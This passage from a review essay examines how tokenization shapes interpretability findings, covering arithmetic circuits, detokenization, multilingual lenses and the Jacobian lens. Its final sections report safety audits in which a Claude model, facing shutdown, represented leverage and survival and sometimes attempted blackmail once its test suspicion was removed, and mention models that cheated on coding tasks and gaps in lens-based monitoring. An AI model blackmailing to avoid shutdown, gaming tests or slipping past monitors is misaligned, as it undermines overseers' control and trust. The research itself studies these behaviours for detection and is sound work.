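The stated reasons aren't always accurate, though. Rai and colleagues say they left out GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B because both tokenizers split most two- and three-digit numbers. For GPT-2, this conflicts with the count of 819 single-token numbers and with what Mueller and colleagues say. GPT-2's accuracy of 0% on every version of the addition task was reason enough to drop it. The case for dropping Qwen2.5-7B is less clear. The model scored 28.6% on plain sums and between 17.2% and 85.0% on questions in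 words, depending on the phrasing. Since the expected answer for Qwen was only a fragment of the number, it's hard to know how far these scores reflect an inability to add.

### What the model computes before its first digit

*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) argues that the tokenizer also changes the task, so it may be more than a practical obstacle that a more flexible method could remove without changing what researchers find. To answer 347 + 231, Llama-3 has to produce "578" in one step, so it must have worked out all three digits by then. Gemma 2 writes one digit at a time and needs only the "5" before its first step. In training, Llama-3 gets no credit for the two correct digits if it writes "579", whereas Gemma 2 gets a separate training signal for each digit.

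To test this, Baeumel and colleagues trained small four-layer models on three-digit addition and varied how the models read numbers separately from how they wrote them. They reversed all numbers, putting the units first, so that a model writing one digit at a time never needed a later digit to work out the current one. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read information from an internal vector, to identify each digit of the answer from the vector at the equals sign.

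| Numbers in the question | Numbers in the answer | Fully correct answers | Answer digits that probes could read at "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit per token | One digit per token | 100% | Units only |
| Whole number per token | One digit per token | 98.6% | Units only |
| One digit per token | Whole number per token | 98.9% | All three |
| Whole number per token | Whole number per token | 85.3% | All three |

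The last column depends entirely on how the model writes its answer. Models that wrote one digit at a time had computed only the first digit, and probes for the other two stayed near chance at every layer.

The evidence about what the models compute is stronger than the evidence about how hard the task is to learn. Baeumel and colleagues argue that the form of the answer also determines this difficulty, based on training curves across ten random seeds. But the accuracy figures, which come from the five best versions of each model, are nearly the same in the first three rows. Only the models that both read and wrote whole numbers did clearly worse.

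These were tiny models with reversed numbers. The usual order is more complicated because the first digit can depend on carries from later columns. In 347 + 253 = 600, a model can't write the "6" without doing some work on the other two columns. Baeumel and colleagues report that models partly work out later digits when the task requires it, even though training doesn't reward this at that step.

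This affects how to read the one-token studies. Mamidanna and colleagues found that when Llama-3-8B adds three numbers, the positions don't need to exchange information for almost the first half of the layers. The last position then collects information from the others in two layers and finishes the sum alone. A model stripped down to this scheme still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model had solved. But with a one-token answer, the model has only one position at which to finish. A model that writes three digits has a new last position for each one, and might spread the calculation over all three.

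*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies separate circuits for different digit positions in an answer and confirms their roles by intervening on them. The results suggest that in simple arithmetic tasks, models process numbers digit by digit as well as representing them that way.

The tokenizer can even affect whether a model learns a pattern that interpretability researchers look for. *Convergent Evolution* compared two tokenizers on the addition of six-digit numbers. With tokens of up to three digits, the models learned vectors that encode a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 and 10. With tokens of up to six digits, each number fits in one token, which is convenient for interpretability, but the models learned no such pattern.

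Baeumel and colleagues examined 120 papers on numerical reasoning from major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only about 10% reported how the models split numbers into tokens, and 69% compared models that split numbers differently without reporting the difference.

### Measuring an answer of several tokens

The direct way to study Gemma or Qwen is to adapt the measure to cover every token of the answer. Sun (2025) did this for circuits in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, and writes that, "to the best of our knowledge", "almost all of the mechanistic interpretability literature" concerns tasks with a one-token output. This is an impression rather than a count, but the arithmetic studies above fit it.

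Suppose the right answer to a sum is 57, and the model writes it as two tokens, "5" and then "7". It gives "5" a probability of 0.9 and, after "5", gives "7" a probability of 0.9, so the probability of the whole answer is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A researcher then patches a component that matters only for the second digit, and the probability of "7" falls to 0.1. The probability of the whole answer falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, but the probability of "5" stays at 0.9. If the researcher measured only the first token, they would conclude that the component plays no part in the sum.

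Sun proposes two measures that would catch this. Both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Let $p$ be the prompt, $t_1, \dots, t_n$ the tokens of the answer, $\mathbb{P}$ the normal model's probabilities and $\mathbb{P}^{\text{do}}$ the probabilities after patching. The first measure, next-token patching, is

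$$\text{KL}\big(\mathbb{P}[t_1 \mid p] \,\|\, \mathbb{P}^{\text{do}}[t_1 \mid p]\big) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} \text{KL}\big(\mathbb{P}[t_i \mid p, t^*_{<i}] \,\|\, \mathbb{P}^{\text{do}}[t_i \mid p, t^*_{<i}]\big)$$

where $t^*_{<i}$ stands for the correct tokens before position $i$. The researcher supplies the correct answer so far, measures how much the patch changes the prediction of the next token, and adds up the changes. The second measure, joint-token patching, compares the probabilities of whole answers:

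$$\text{KL}\big(\mathbb{P}[t_1 \dots t_n \mid p] \,\|\, \mathbb{P}^{\text{do}}[t_1 \dots t_n \mid p]\big)$$

For an answer of two tokens this equals

$$\text{KL}\big(\mathbb{P}[t_1 \mid p] \,\|\, \mathbb{P}^{\text{do}}[t_1 \mid p]\big) + \mathbb{E}_{t_1 \sim \mathbb{P}}\Big[\text{KL}\big(\mathbb{P}[t_2 \mid p, t_1] \,\|\, \mathbb{P}^{\text{do}}[t_2 \mid p, t_1]\big)\Big]$$

The first terms are the same. In the second term, next-token patching assumes the model has written "5", while joint-token patching averages over every first token the unpatched model might have written, weighted by its probability.

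In the example, the first term is zero under both measures. If we treat all the wrong second digits as one alternative, the second term of next-token patching is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. The result for joint-token patching also depends on what the patch does after a wrong first digit. It is 0.9 × 1.76, or about 1.58, if the patch does nothing there, and 1.76 if the patch has the same effect there. Both measures detect the component that the first-token measure missed.

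Joint-token patching takes far more computation than next-token patching. Next-token patching needs only the correct answer, so a researcher can compute it exactly. Joint-token patching has to account for every possible beginning. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a two-token answer has 50,000 possible first tokens, and a three-token answer has 2.5 billion possible first pairs, so in practice a researcher would have to approximate. Sun used next-token patching for the arithmetic experiments. Because this method always supplies the correct earlier digits, it can't show how the model continues after a mistake.

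### Sums of different lengths in Gemma

With this measure, Sun could study addition in Gemma-2-2b, which splits numbers into single digits. Each of the two numbers being added had between one and eight digits, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. For each combination, Sun ranked the model's more than 79,000 connections by estimated importance. Sun counted two combinations as using equivalent circuits if the correlation between their rankings was at least 0.6.

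By this standard the 64 combinations formed about five families:

- both numbers have the same length
- their lengths differ by one digit
- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer
- the second number has a single digit

Addition gives the same result in either order, so a model with one general method should treat a long number plus a short one like a short number plus a long one. Gemma-2-2b used noticeably different circuits for the two orders, and its accuracy sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points.

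The number of families depends on the threshold. At 0.4 all 64 combinations belong to one family, and as the threshold approaches 1 each combination becomes its own family. The ranking also gives equal weight to thousands of connections that barely matter. But Sun found similar groups with a method that doesn't use the threshold, which makes the five families more credible. Different circuits could still carry out the same procedure, as the copying experiments with common and rare tokens showed, and Sun accepts that this comparison wouldn't detect it. The safest reading is that Gemma-2-2b has a common core for addition and relies on its parts to different degrees depending on the lengths of the numbers.

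The arithmetic studies with one-token answers had little chance of finding this. Their answers were below 1,000, so they could compare a one-digit number with a three-digit one, but not a two-digit number with a seven-digit one. We don't know whether Llama-3 would show the same families, since Sun tested addition only in Gemma. The extension to several tokens also still relied on matching positions. Each prompt and its corrupted partner had operands of the same lengths, which is easy to arrange when the tokenizer splits every digit.

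## Words and names that span several tokens

The pieces of a word often mean nothing on their own, unlike the tokens "5" and "7" that Gemma-2 reads for 57, which stand for five tens and seven units. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama-2's tokenizer splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The same tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four.

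Many names, technical terms and non-English words take several tokens, which a model has to combine into a single meaning before it can use them. Researchers call this detokenization. Studies that use only one-token words don't test this process. In the indirect object task, for example, "Mary" is one token with its own vector, but the model would have to build a vector for "Dursley" from several tokens.

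### Erasure and the inner lexicon

The first detailed accounts of detokenization appeared in 2024 and mostly concern Llama-2-7B, now an old model. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on the residual stream at a single position to predict the current token, the next one, or one of the three before it. At the last token of a multi-token name, the probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, the probes no longer recovered "Star" as the previous token, or even "Wars" as the current one. This drop did not occur at other tokens, including "Star". The same drop appeared at the end of ordinary multi-token words, and in Llama-3-8B.

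Feucht and colleagues call this erasure and suspect that the model overwrites the pieces with a representation of the whole. The evidence is indirect because the probes show only that information about the pieces becomes unreadable, not what replaces it. They also used erasure to list the units a model seems to recognise. For Llama-2-7B, they recovered about 1,800 sequences from 500 Wikipedia articles. Of these, 44.9% were multi-token words or named entities, but the method missed over 98% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8B, whose vocabulary is four times as large, only 5% of the sequences were words or entities. The rest included longer phrases, such as "gold medalists", and pieces of code.

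Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for the representation of the whole word. They first tested whether Llama-2-7B represents real multi-token words differently from nonsense made by shuffling the tokens of real words. A simple classifier told the two apart with 89% accuracy from the vector at the last token, but only 61% from the vector at the second-to-last token. The model therefore evidently represents the tokens as a word once the word is complete.

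The logit lens can't list multi-token words, so the researchers used Patchscopes to find out which word a vector stood for. Patchscopes inserts an internal vector into a different prompt, in this case one asking the model to repeat a word twice. If the model receives only that vector and writes out all the tokens of "northeastern", the vector must have contained the whole word. This worked for 64% of multi-token words with vectors from layers 5 to 7, and for 77.4% with a vector from at least one layer.

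Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model has an "inner lexicon" larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. They could not decode the other 22.6% of words from any layer, which suggests that the lexicon doesn't cover them. However, the model might instead spread such a word over several positions, or represent it in a form that this prompt doesn't reveal.

They also artificially split single-token words, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". A version of the logit lens does work here, because "cats" has its own vocabulary entry. It recovered 93.2% of the words in at least one layer. This is higher than the figure for naturally split words, but the two can't be compared directly because the methods differed.

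One of their experiments shows that the model's later computation depends on the rebuilt word. Llama-2-7B named the right capital for 95% of countries with one-token names, and for 88% when the researchers split those names in two. When they then removed the feed-forward updates that matched the country's name, which occurred in about 5% of layers, accuracy fell to 41%. Removing an equal number of random updates lowered it only to 74%.

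Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied the process without running the model at all. They broke the attention scores in GPT-2's first layer into six terms, one of which depends almost entirely on the two tokens involved:

$$T_{i,j,h} = \frac{e_i \, W_h \, e_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector GPT-2 looks up for the current token, $e_j$ is the vector for an earlier token, $W_h$ comes from the weights of attention head $h$, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are scaling factors. A high value means the current token tends to attend to the earlier one. For the token "iens", the highest-scoring token in the whole vocabulary for head 7 is "sap", as in "sapiens", and the second highest is "Al", as in "Aliens". Other terms depend on position and favour nearby tokens, so the head tends to attend to related tokens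 close by.

This analysis compares pairs of tokens and needs no vector for the whole word, so it works on words that GPT-2's tokenizer actually splits. However, it covers only attention in one layer of one small model. Kamoda and colleagues also do not explain how GPT-2 avoids merging a one-token word with the word before it.

### A signal from attention, combined by the feed-forward network

The most detailed account so far comes from Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They wanted to know which components rebuild a word and why this sometimes fails. To measure success, they compared two ways of feeding the same word to Llama-2-7B. One is the canonical tokenization, meaning the cut that the tokenizer itself makes, which for "table" is a single token. The other is an artificial cut, such as "ta" and "ble". Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between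 the two resulting vectors at the last token of the word:

$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\big(h_{\text{split}},\, h_{\text{whole}}\big)$$

Both vectors come from layer 30 of 32, late enough for the computation to have settled. A canonicity of 1 means they point in the same direction, so the model has fully recovered the word.

Splitting the same word in different places can lead to very different predictions. After "ad" and "vanced", the model continues much as it would after "advanced", with words like "technology". After "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". Canonicity tracks this behaviour reasonably well. Across the whole word pool, the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity led to the same top prediction as the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth.

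Busigin and Pinter then built more than 12,000 pairs of split words. Each pair has one successful split and one failed split that share one token.

| Token in common | Successful split | Failed split | What could explain the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | po·or (canonicity 0.91) | err·or (0.48) | What attention brings from the first token |
| First | fo·lder (0.94) | fo·od (0.51) | How the model processes the last token |

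In "poor" and "error", the model starts with the same vector at the last position, "or", so anything that differs there later must have come from the first token through attention. The researchers patched one component's output from "poor" into the run on "error" and checked how close the final vector had come to that of "poor". Before patching, the average similarity for such pairs was 0.44, and the successful splits scored 0.91. Patching the attention output at Layer 1 (the second layer, since the count starts at zero) raised it to 0.69. The fraction of the gap closed is therefore

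$$\frac{0.69 - 0.44}{0.91 - 0.44} \approx 0.53$$

No other single component had as large an effect. Attention always carries some information between neighbouring words, so Busigin and Pinter also patched pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", where the model has nothing to reassemble. Patching closed only 6.2% of the gap for these pairs, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

For "folder" and "food", the result was reversed. Both begin with "fo", so attention delivers nearly the same signal, and patching that signal closed just 1% of the gap. Patching the output of the Layer 1 feed-forward network, which comes after attention in the layer, closed 53%. Attention therefore sends information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last piece.

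These patches also change what the model writes. Patching attention raised the share of failed splits whose top prediction matched that of the intact word from 3.5% to 27.6%. The share for successful splits was 60.4%, so Layer 1 attention accounts for a large part of the difference but not most of it.

The signal from attention is weak. Three heads produce most of it, and their output points only slightly towards the vector for the whole word. When Busigin and Pinter gradually increased the feed-forward output from zero to its normal strength, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They argue that this rules out a discrete lookup, in which the network finds a stored word and inserts it. But Kaplan and colleagues had described their lexicon as "soft", with several vectors blended into one word, so the two accounts may be more similar than they appear.

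Longer splits take a few more layers. The residual stream at the last token closed 80% of the gap by Layer 2 for two-token splits and by Layer 6 for six-token splits. The tokens in the middle pass information along, each about one layer later than the one before.

The same two steps appeared in all twelve models tested, from eight families, but at different depths. For two-token splits, the six models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, closed 80% of the gap by Layers 1 to 3. The five models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position took until Layers 5 to 10, and BLOOM, which uses a third scheme, took until Layer 5. Model size did not explain the difference. GPT-2 is in the slower group, so findings about where it assembles words may transfer poorly to newer models such as Llama and Gemma.

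Busigin and Pinter trained a probe to predict from an early layer whether a split would succeed. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is guessing. In Llama-2-7B, AUROC reached 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. Across the twelve models, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 in sentences. They compared only the top and bottom fifths by canonicity, which makes the task easier than judging an arbitrary word.

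### Split words that had to be whole

Busigin and Pinter study how models handle multi-token words, but they had to use single-token words and split them artificially. This is because canonicity compares a split word with its one-token version, and a natural multi-token word such as "Dursley" has no such version. Of their 338,850 candidates, only 8,933 (2.6%) were single tokens in Llama-2-7B. Even in Gemma-2-2B, which has a much larger vocabulary, only 8.3% were.

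Many of the excluded strings are surely obscure, but Busigin and Pinter point out that detokenization arguably matters most for rare words, technical terms and proper names. They leave open whether their mechanism applies to words that the tokenizer itself splits.

Results from artificially split words may not apply to words that the tokenizer splits naturally. In Llama-2's training data, "northeastern" is always the same four tokens, but "poor" is almost never split into "po" and "or". An artificial split therefore tests how the model processes an unfamiliar sequence, whereas a natural split produces one it was trained on. The model might process the familiar sequence in the same way, only better, or it might have learned something specific to that sequence.

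Some evidence from naturally split words supports the attention step. Kaplan and colleagues measured attention in 5,571 words that Llama-2-7B reads as two tokens. In the first two or three layers, the second token attended strongly to the first, more than a one-token word attends to the word before it. It attended much less in later layers. The stronger attention from "iens" to "sap" in GPT-2 is also consistent with this. The evidence for the feed-forward step is weaker, because Kaplan and colleagues also ran those experiments on one-token words that they had cut or misspelled.

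Busigin and Pinter write that studying natural splits would require another reference or a test of behaviour. The prompt that asks a model to repeat a word could plausibly serve as that test, since it already works for most multi-token words.

### Where a model recalls facts about a name

Datasets for factual recall are about real people, places and works, whose names often span several tokens. Researchers usually study the last token of the name. Feucht and colleagues trace this practice to Meng and colleagues (2022), who found that facts about "The Space Needle" were concentrated at its final token, "le". This is probably because a model processes text from left to right. After "Space", the text could still continue with "Jam" or "Station", so the model can't yet add facts about Seattle.

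The last token has since become a standard way to represent the whole name. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025), for instance, gives the model the sentence twice, so that the second mention of each entity can use the full context, and represents the entity by the vector at its last token.

*On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) tested how much of the name this vector contains by training models to regenerate a full name from its last token alone. The models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, and they did better on frequent names. Recovering "France" from its only token is much easier than recovering "Mandelbrot" from "t". The researchers conclude that the last token does not generally store the entire mention. However, a vector can contain what a model knows about Mandelbrot without containing the spelling, so the result is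 weaker evidence that the meaning is missing.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) raises a more serious problem for the convention. In a test with 100 sentences whose subjects were single tokens, the token just after the subject, such as "is" or "plays", became more important for recalling the fact in every model. The researchers suggest that a long name gives the model several positions over which to gather information, while a one-token name gives it only one, so some of the processing moves to the next word. One-token subjects also tend to be more famous, which might contribute to the effect, and 100 sentences is a small sample. Still, the result suggests that the finding that facts are recalled at the last subject token partly reflects the length of the subjects in the standard datasets.

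### The first token of an answer

Multi-token answers pose a different difficulty because the model generates them one token at a time, and researchers often look only at the first. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) checked whether this matters using MQuAKE, a dataset of facts with both one-token and multi-token answers. The paper tracked the layer at which the correct token first reached a high rank.

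| Model | One-token answer | First token of a longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | Layer 15 | Layer 25 |
| Llama-3-8B | Layer 20 | Layer 25 |

The later tokens of a long answer appeared in earlier layers than the first token did. The researchers suggest that the first token is harder because the model must anticipate the rest of the answer before producing it. Longer answers are probably also less common names, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations. Either way, a study limited to one-token answers would have placed factual recall several layers too early for longer answers.

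The first token also has a special role in knowledge editing, where researchers change a fact in a trained model, such as who is president. *Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that before an edit, the model assigns low probability to only some tokens of the new answer, especially the first. Given "Joe", it can predict "Biden" from its existing training.

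*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) uses this to undo edits by optimising only the next token. To justify the shortcut, the researchers made an edited model start its answer with the token the original model would have chosen. The two models then agreed far more often on the following tokens than they had on the first. This supports the shortcut for the short, well-known facts they tested. The shortcut would not help much with answers that begin with the same token, such as "New York" and "New Delhi".

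Using all the tokens doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Evaluators often use teacher forcing, supplying the correct earlier tokens before the model predicts each new one. Suppose an edit is meant to change the model's answer from "Donald Trump" to "Joe Biden" but fails completely. With teacher forcing, the model gets "Joe" wrong, the evaluator supplies "Joe", and the model correctly adds "Biden". It gets half the tokens right, although a user would still see "Donald Trump".

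*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared teacher forcing with free generation, in which the model continues from its own output. Every editing method scored lower in free generation, and the weaker ones dropped the most. Editing evaluations have been slow to move away from teacher forcing. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) describes it as widely used and notes that the edited answers in most datasets are under five tokens long. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), however, treats free generation as a core measure, because one wrong token can change everything the model generates after it.

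### Languages with few one-token words

The single-token requirement is most restrictive outside English. Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, is a common measure of how finely a tokenizer splits a language. *FineWeb2* (2025), a project that prepares training text in over a thousand languages, compared tokenizers by fertility and by the share of words they split. It found that the tokenizers of Llama-3, Mistral, Phi-3 and Command-R all cover Telugu poorly. Kaplan and colleagues cite studies in which a text takes up to 13 times as many tokens in another language as in English.

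Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) worked under this requirement in a well-known paper, *Do Llamas Work in English?*, which tested whether Llama-2 processes other languages through English. In one task, the model translated the French "fleur" into Chinese. The logit lens showed the English "flower" in the middle layers and the Chinese 花 only near the end.

To compare the two probabilities directly, the researchers needed words that were one token in both languages. They searched Llama-2's vocabulary for one-token Chinese words with a one-token English translation, and found 139. They then translated these words into German, French and Russian, and dropped any that began with the same token as the English word. Most of the Russian words took several tokens, so the researchers had to count the tokens that could begin each word.

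| Language | Words used | Share that are one token |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 139 | 100% |
| French | 56 | 55% |
| German | 104 | 43% |
| Russian | 115 | 13% |

When Llama-2 only had to repeat a word, the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English equivalent rose at the same time. In the other languages, the English word's probability rose first. Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenization may be the reason, and that the model relies less on English as an intermediate step when a language has its own tokens.

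The lack of whole-word tokens might push the model's computation closer to English. Or it might only affect what the lens can show, since the lens can list "flower" but has no entry for a Russian word split into several tokens.

*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) provides some evidence for the second explanation. It compares the logit lens with a probe that doesn't use the vocabulary and instead measures which language's typical vectors an internal vector most resembles. On the same vectors, the probe gave more weight to the language of the prompt and less to English than the logit lens did. The gap was largest in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1. But the probe is trained on vectors produced by text in each language, so it may also be detecting script or tokenization, and Bayazit and colleagues stress that there is no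 ground truth for deciding which method is right. The 27 languages they tested also exclude those with very little training text, whose words tend to be split into the most tokens.

Other multilingual studies handle multi-token words in different ways. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) follows 2,862 facts through English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, and expects the model to give the answer as the next token. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) needed workarounds for patching because translations of a sentence differ in length. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) avoids the need for one-token words by extending the logit lens to whole phrases, feeding the model the earlier tokens and scoring each next one. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) deliberately selects difficult cases from 111 languages, choosing 14 that need many more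 tokens than English, half of them in non-Latin scripts. It uses existing knowledge of detokenization to decide which words to add to the vocabulary.

Looking only at the first token can also hide grammatical differences. *The Limits of BPE Tokenization in Polish* (Dawidek, 2026) explains that a Polish verb can show the speaker's gender in its ending, so a man says "zrobiłem" for "I did" and a woman says "zrobiłam". If a tokenizer splits both words after a shared beginning, their first tokens are identical. A study of gender bias that scored only this token would find no difference.

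Models can still assemble words in other languages. Kaplan and colleagues added frequent multi-token Arabic words to Llama-2-7B's vocabulary, using vectors the model had built itself. The model chose the new whole-word token correctly 40.2% of the time, almost as often as the original model chose the right first piece (41.3%). The inner lexicon therefore includes many Arabic words, although the method added only words the model could already decode.

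It is harder to establish how much splitting words into many tokens harms performance. *The Token Tax* (2025) tested ten models on five subjects and found lower accuracy for languages with more tokens per word in all 50 comparisons. But these languages also have less training text, which could also explain the lower accuracy. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) gets closer to a causal answer by training tokenizers that differ only in which of 31 languages they cover. Leaving a language out made models worse at predicting its text in every case, and the effect was larger for languages with less training data.

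Splitting names into fewer tokens may not be enough to solve the problem. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) studied why models struggle to match a name in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, with the same name in Latin letters. Names that took many more tokens in Devanagari benefited somewhat more from a switch to Latin script. But when the researchers romanised the names automatically, performance usually fell, even though the names took fewer tokens. It improved only with the Latin spelling that people use. Two models that split Devanagari into about half as many tokens as a third had gaps of similar size, so familiarity with the written form probably matters at least as much as the number of tokens.

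## Reading a model's thoughts through its vocabulary

A model often works out things it never writes down. To say how many legs a web-spinning animal has, it must first identify a spider, although "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. Researchers use lenses to look for these unwritten steps, and also for signs that a model intends to deceive someone or suspects a test. The lenses that need the least compute can list only single tokens, which limits the thoughts researchers can identify with them.

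### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

A writer known as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It decodes a middle-layer vector as if it were the final one. This works fairly well near the end of a model but badly in earlier layers, because later layers can change which direction stands for which word.

Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and the unembedding vectors were (0, 1) for "spider" and (1, 0) for "the". In a middle layer, the model represents a spider as (3, 0), and the later layers swap the two numbers to give (0, 3). The logit lens applied to (3, 0) gives "the" a logit of 3 and "spider" a logit of 0. A lens would have to swap the numbers first to get "spider".

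The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates what the later layers do to a vector on average. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it in July 2026 and used it to study Anthropic's Claude models. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry gives how much one number in the final vector changes when one number in the middle-layer vector changes slightly. The researchers average these tables:

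$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, $h_{L,t'}$ is the residual stream after the last layer, $L$, at the same or a later position $t'$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over positions and prompts. Including later positions lets the lens pick up words the model might output further on, as well as the next one. Averaging over prompts separates a general readiness to output a word from how the model uses that word in one text. The researchers used a thousand texts of 128 tokens each, though ten texts were enough to outperform the older lenses.

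To read a vector, they compute

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ converts the vector $h_\ell$ into an estimate of its effect on the final layer. The function norm is the model's usual rescaling before output, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. In the toy example, $J_\ell$ would be the matrix that swaps the two numbers. If $J_\ell$ leaves $h_\ell$ unchanged, the formula is the logit lens.

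An earlier correction, the tuned lens, learns a map for each layer that best predicts the model's final output, so it can show the answer instead of the steps leading to it. On a question where Claude had to identify Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens listed "red" from layer 38 onwards, on a scale where the last layer is 100. The logit lens listed only fragments such as "vah" below layer 58, and later "Mars" and then "red". The Jacobian lens listed "color", "Mars" and "red" in that order.

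Gurnee and colleagues then compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. The Jacobian lens recovered the concept most often on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The researchers had chosen only intermediate concepts that were single-token words.

### What the lens listed in Claude models

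For the question about the web-spinning animal, the lens listed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. To find out whether the model used this concept, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the vector's component along "spider" with one along "ant", and the answer changed from "8" to "6". On 50 similar two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

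Swapping the concepts took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. If the direction for "spider" already contained some of "8", so that the concept swap changed the answer directly, both swaps should work at the same depth.

Opus 4.5 also solved (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps. In the lens's ranking, 21 reached the top first, then 42, then the answer, 49. This result depends on the vocabulary having a token for each of these numbers. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 split every number into digits, so the lens would have no entry for 21 in those models even if they did the calculation the same way.

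Another experiment bears on whether models process other languages through English. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", Sonnet 4.5 answered 大 ("big"), and the lens listed the English "big" in the middle layers. Swapping the English directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to 长 ("long"). This change in the answer is stronger evidence than the list of words. However, the English and Chinese words for "big" may have similar directions, in which case the swap would have altered both.

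The researchers also used the lens in safety audits. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 reads company emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens listed "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, and "threat", "survival" and "shutdown" at the shutdown announcement. It also listed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model suspected a test.

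Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for a list of words related to testing and reran the scenario. The share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The suspicion had probably restrained the model a little, though in most runs it still refused on ethical grounds. The experiment doesn't fully separate what the model represents from what it says. Removing the direction for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write "fake" in its reasoning, and not having written that the scenario is a test may by itself change how the model continues.

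### Concepts that have no token

The lens is limited mainly by the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues write that the concepts it can name are "exactly the set of concepts that have a single-token name". When an auditor gave Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, the lens listed "prompt" and "injection" as separate entries, along with "fake", "fraud" and "poison". A prompt injection is an attempt to smuggle instructions or false information into the text a model reads. A reader who knows the term can combine the two words, but the list doesn't show that they belong together.

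In the blackmail scenario, the lens showed "blackmail" only as "black". The meaning is easy to guess because "leverage" and "scandal" appeared next to it. If nobody had anticipated the plan, a fragment like "black" could easily look like noise. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a plan whose key concept has no single-token name may not show up clearly, even if the model represents it. They also found some lists they couldn't interpret, and don't know whether these reflect noise or concepts that have no single token.

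The limit matters more when auditors search for chosen words automatically, which they must do to check many transcripts. The list of test-related words in the blackmail experiment included fragments such as "hypoth", "synth" and "evalu", so the researchers had to account for how the tokenizer splits words. In another audit, they counted how often "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly", "hidden" and their variants appeared in models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. This worked well because many words for deception are short and common. But many AI safety terms are phrases, such as "reward hacking" or "evaluation awareness", and a search for single tokens can find only parts of them.

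The limit may also explain some failed interventions. The researchers tried replacing one country, month, animal or number word with another in prompts with different questions about it. Replacing France with China, for example, should change the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. Either the model handles small numbers outside the part of its activity that the lens can read, or its working representation of a number doesn't match the direction for the number's token.

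A word's presence in the list is therefore useful evidence, but its absence is much weaker evidence. Tokens aren't the only reason. Sonnet 4.5 continued a Spanish passage in fluent Spanish even when "Spanish" was swapped for "French", but the same swap changed its answer when it had to name an author who wrote in the passage's language. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that a harmful behaviour could likewise become so well practised that it no longer depends on anything the lens can detect, and they don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring on its own.

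### Adding words to the list

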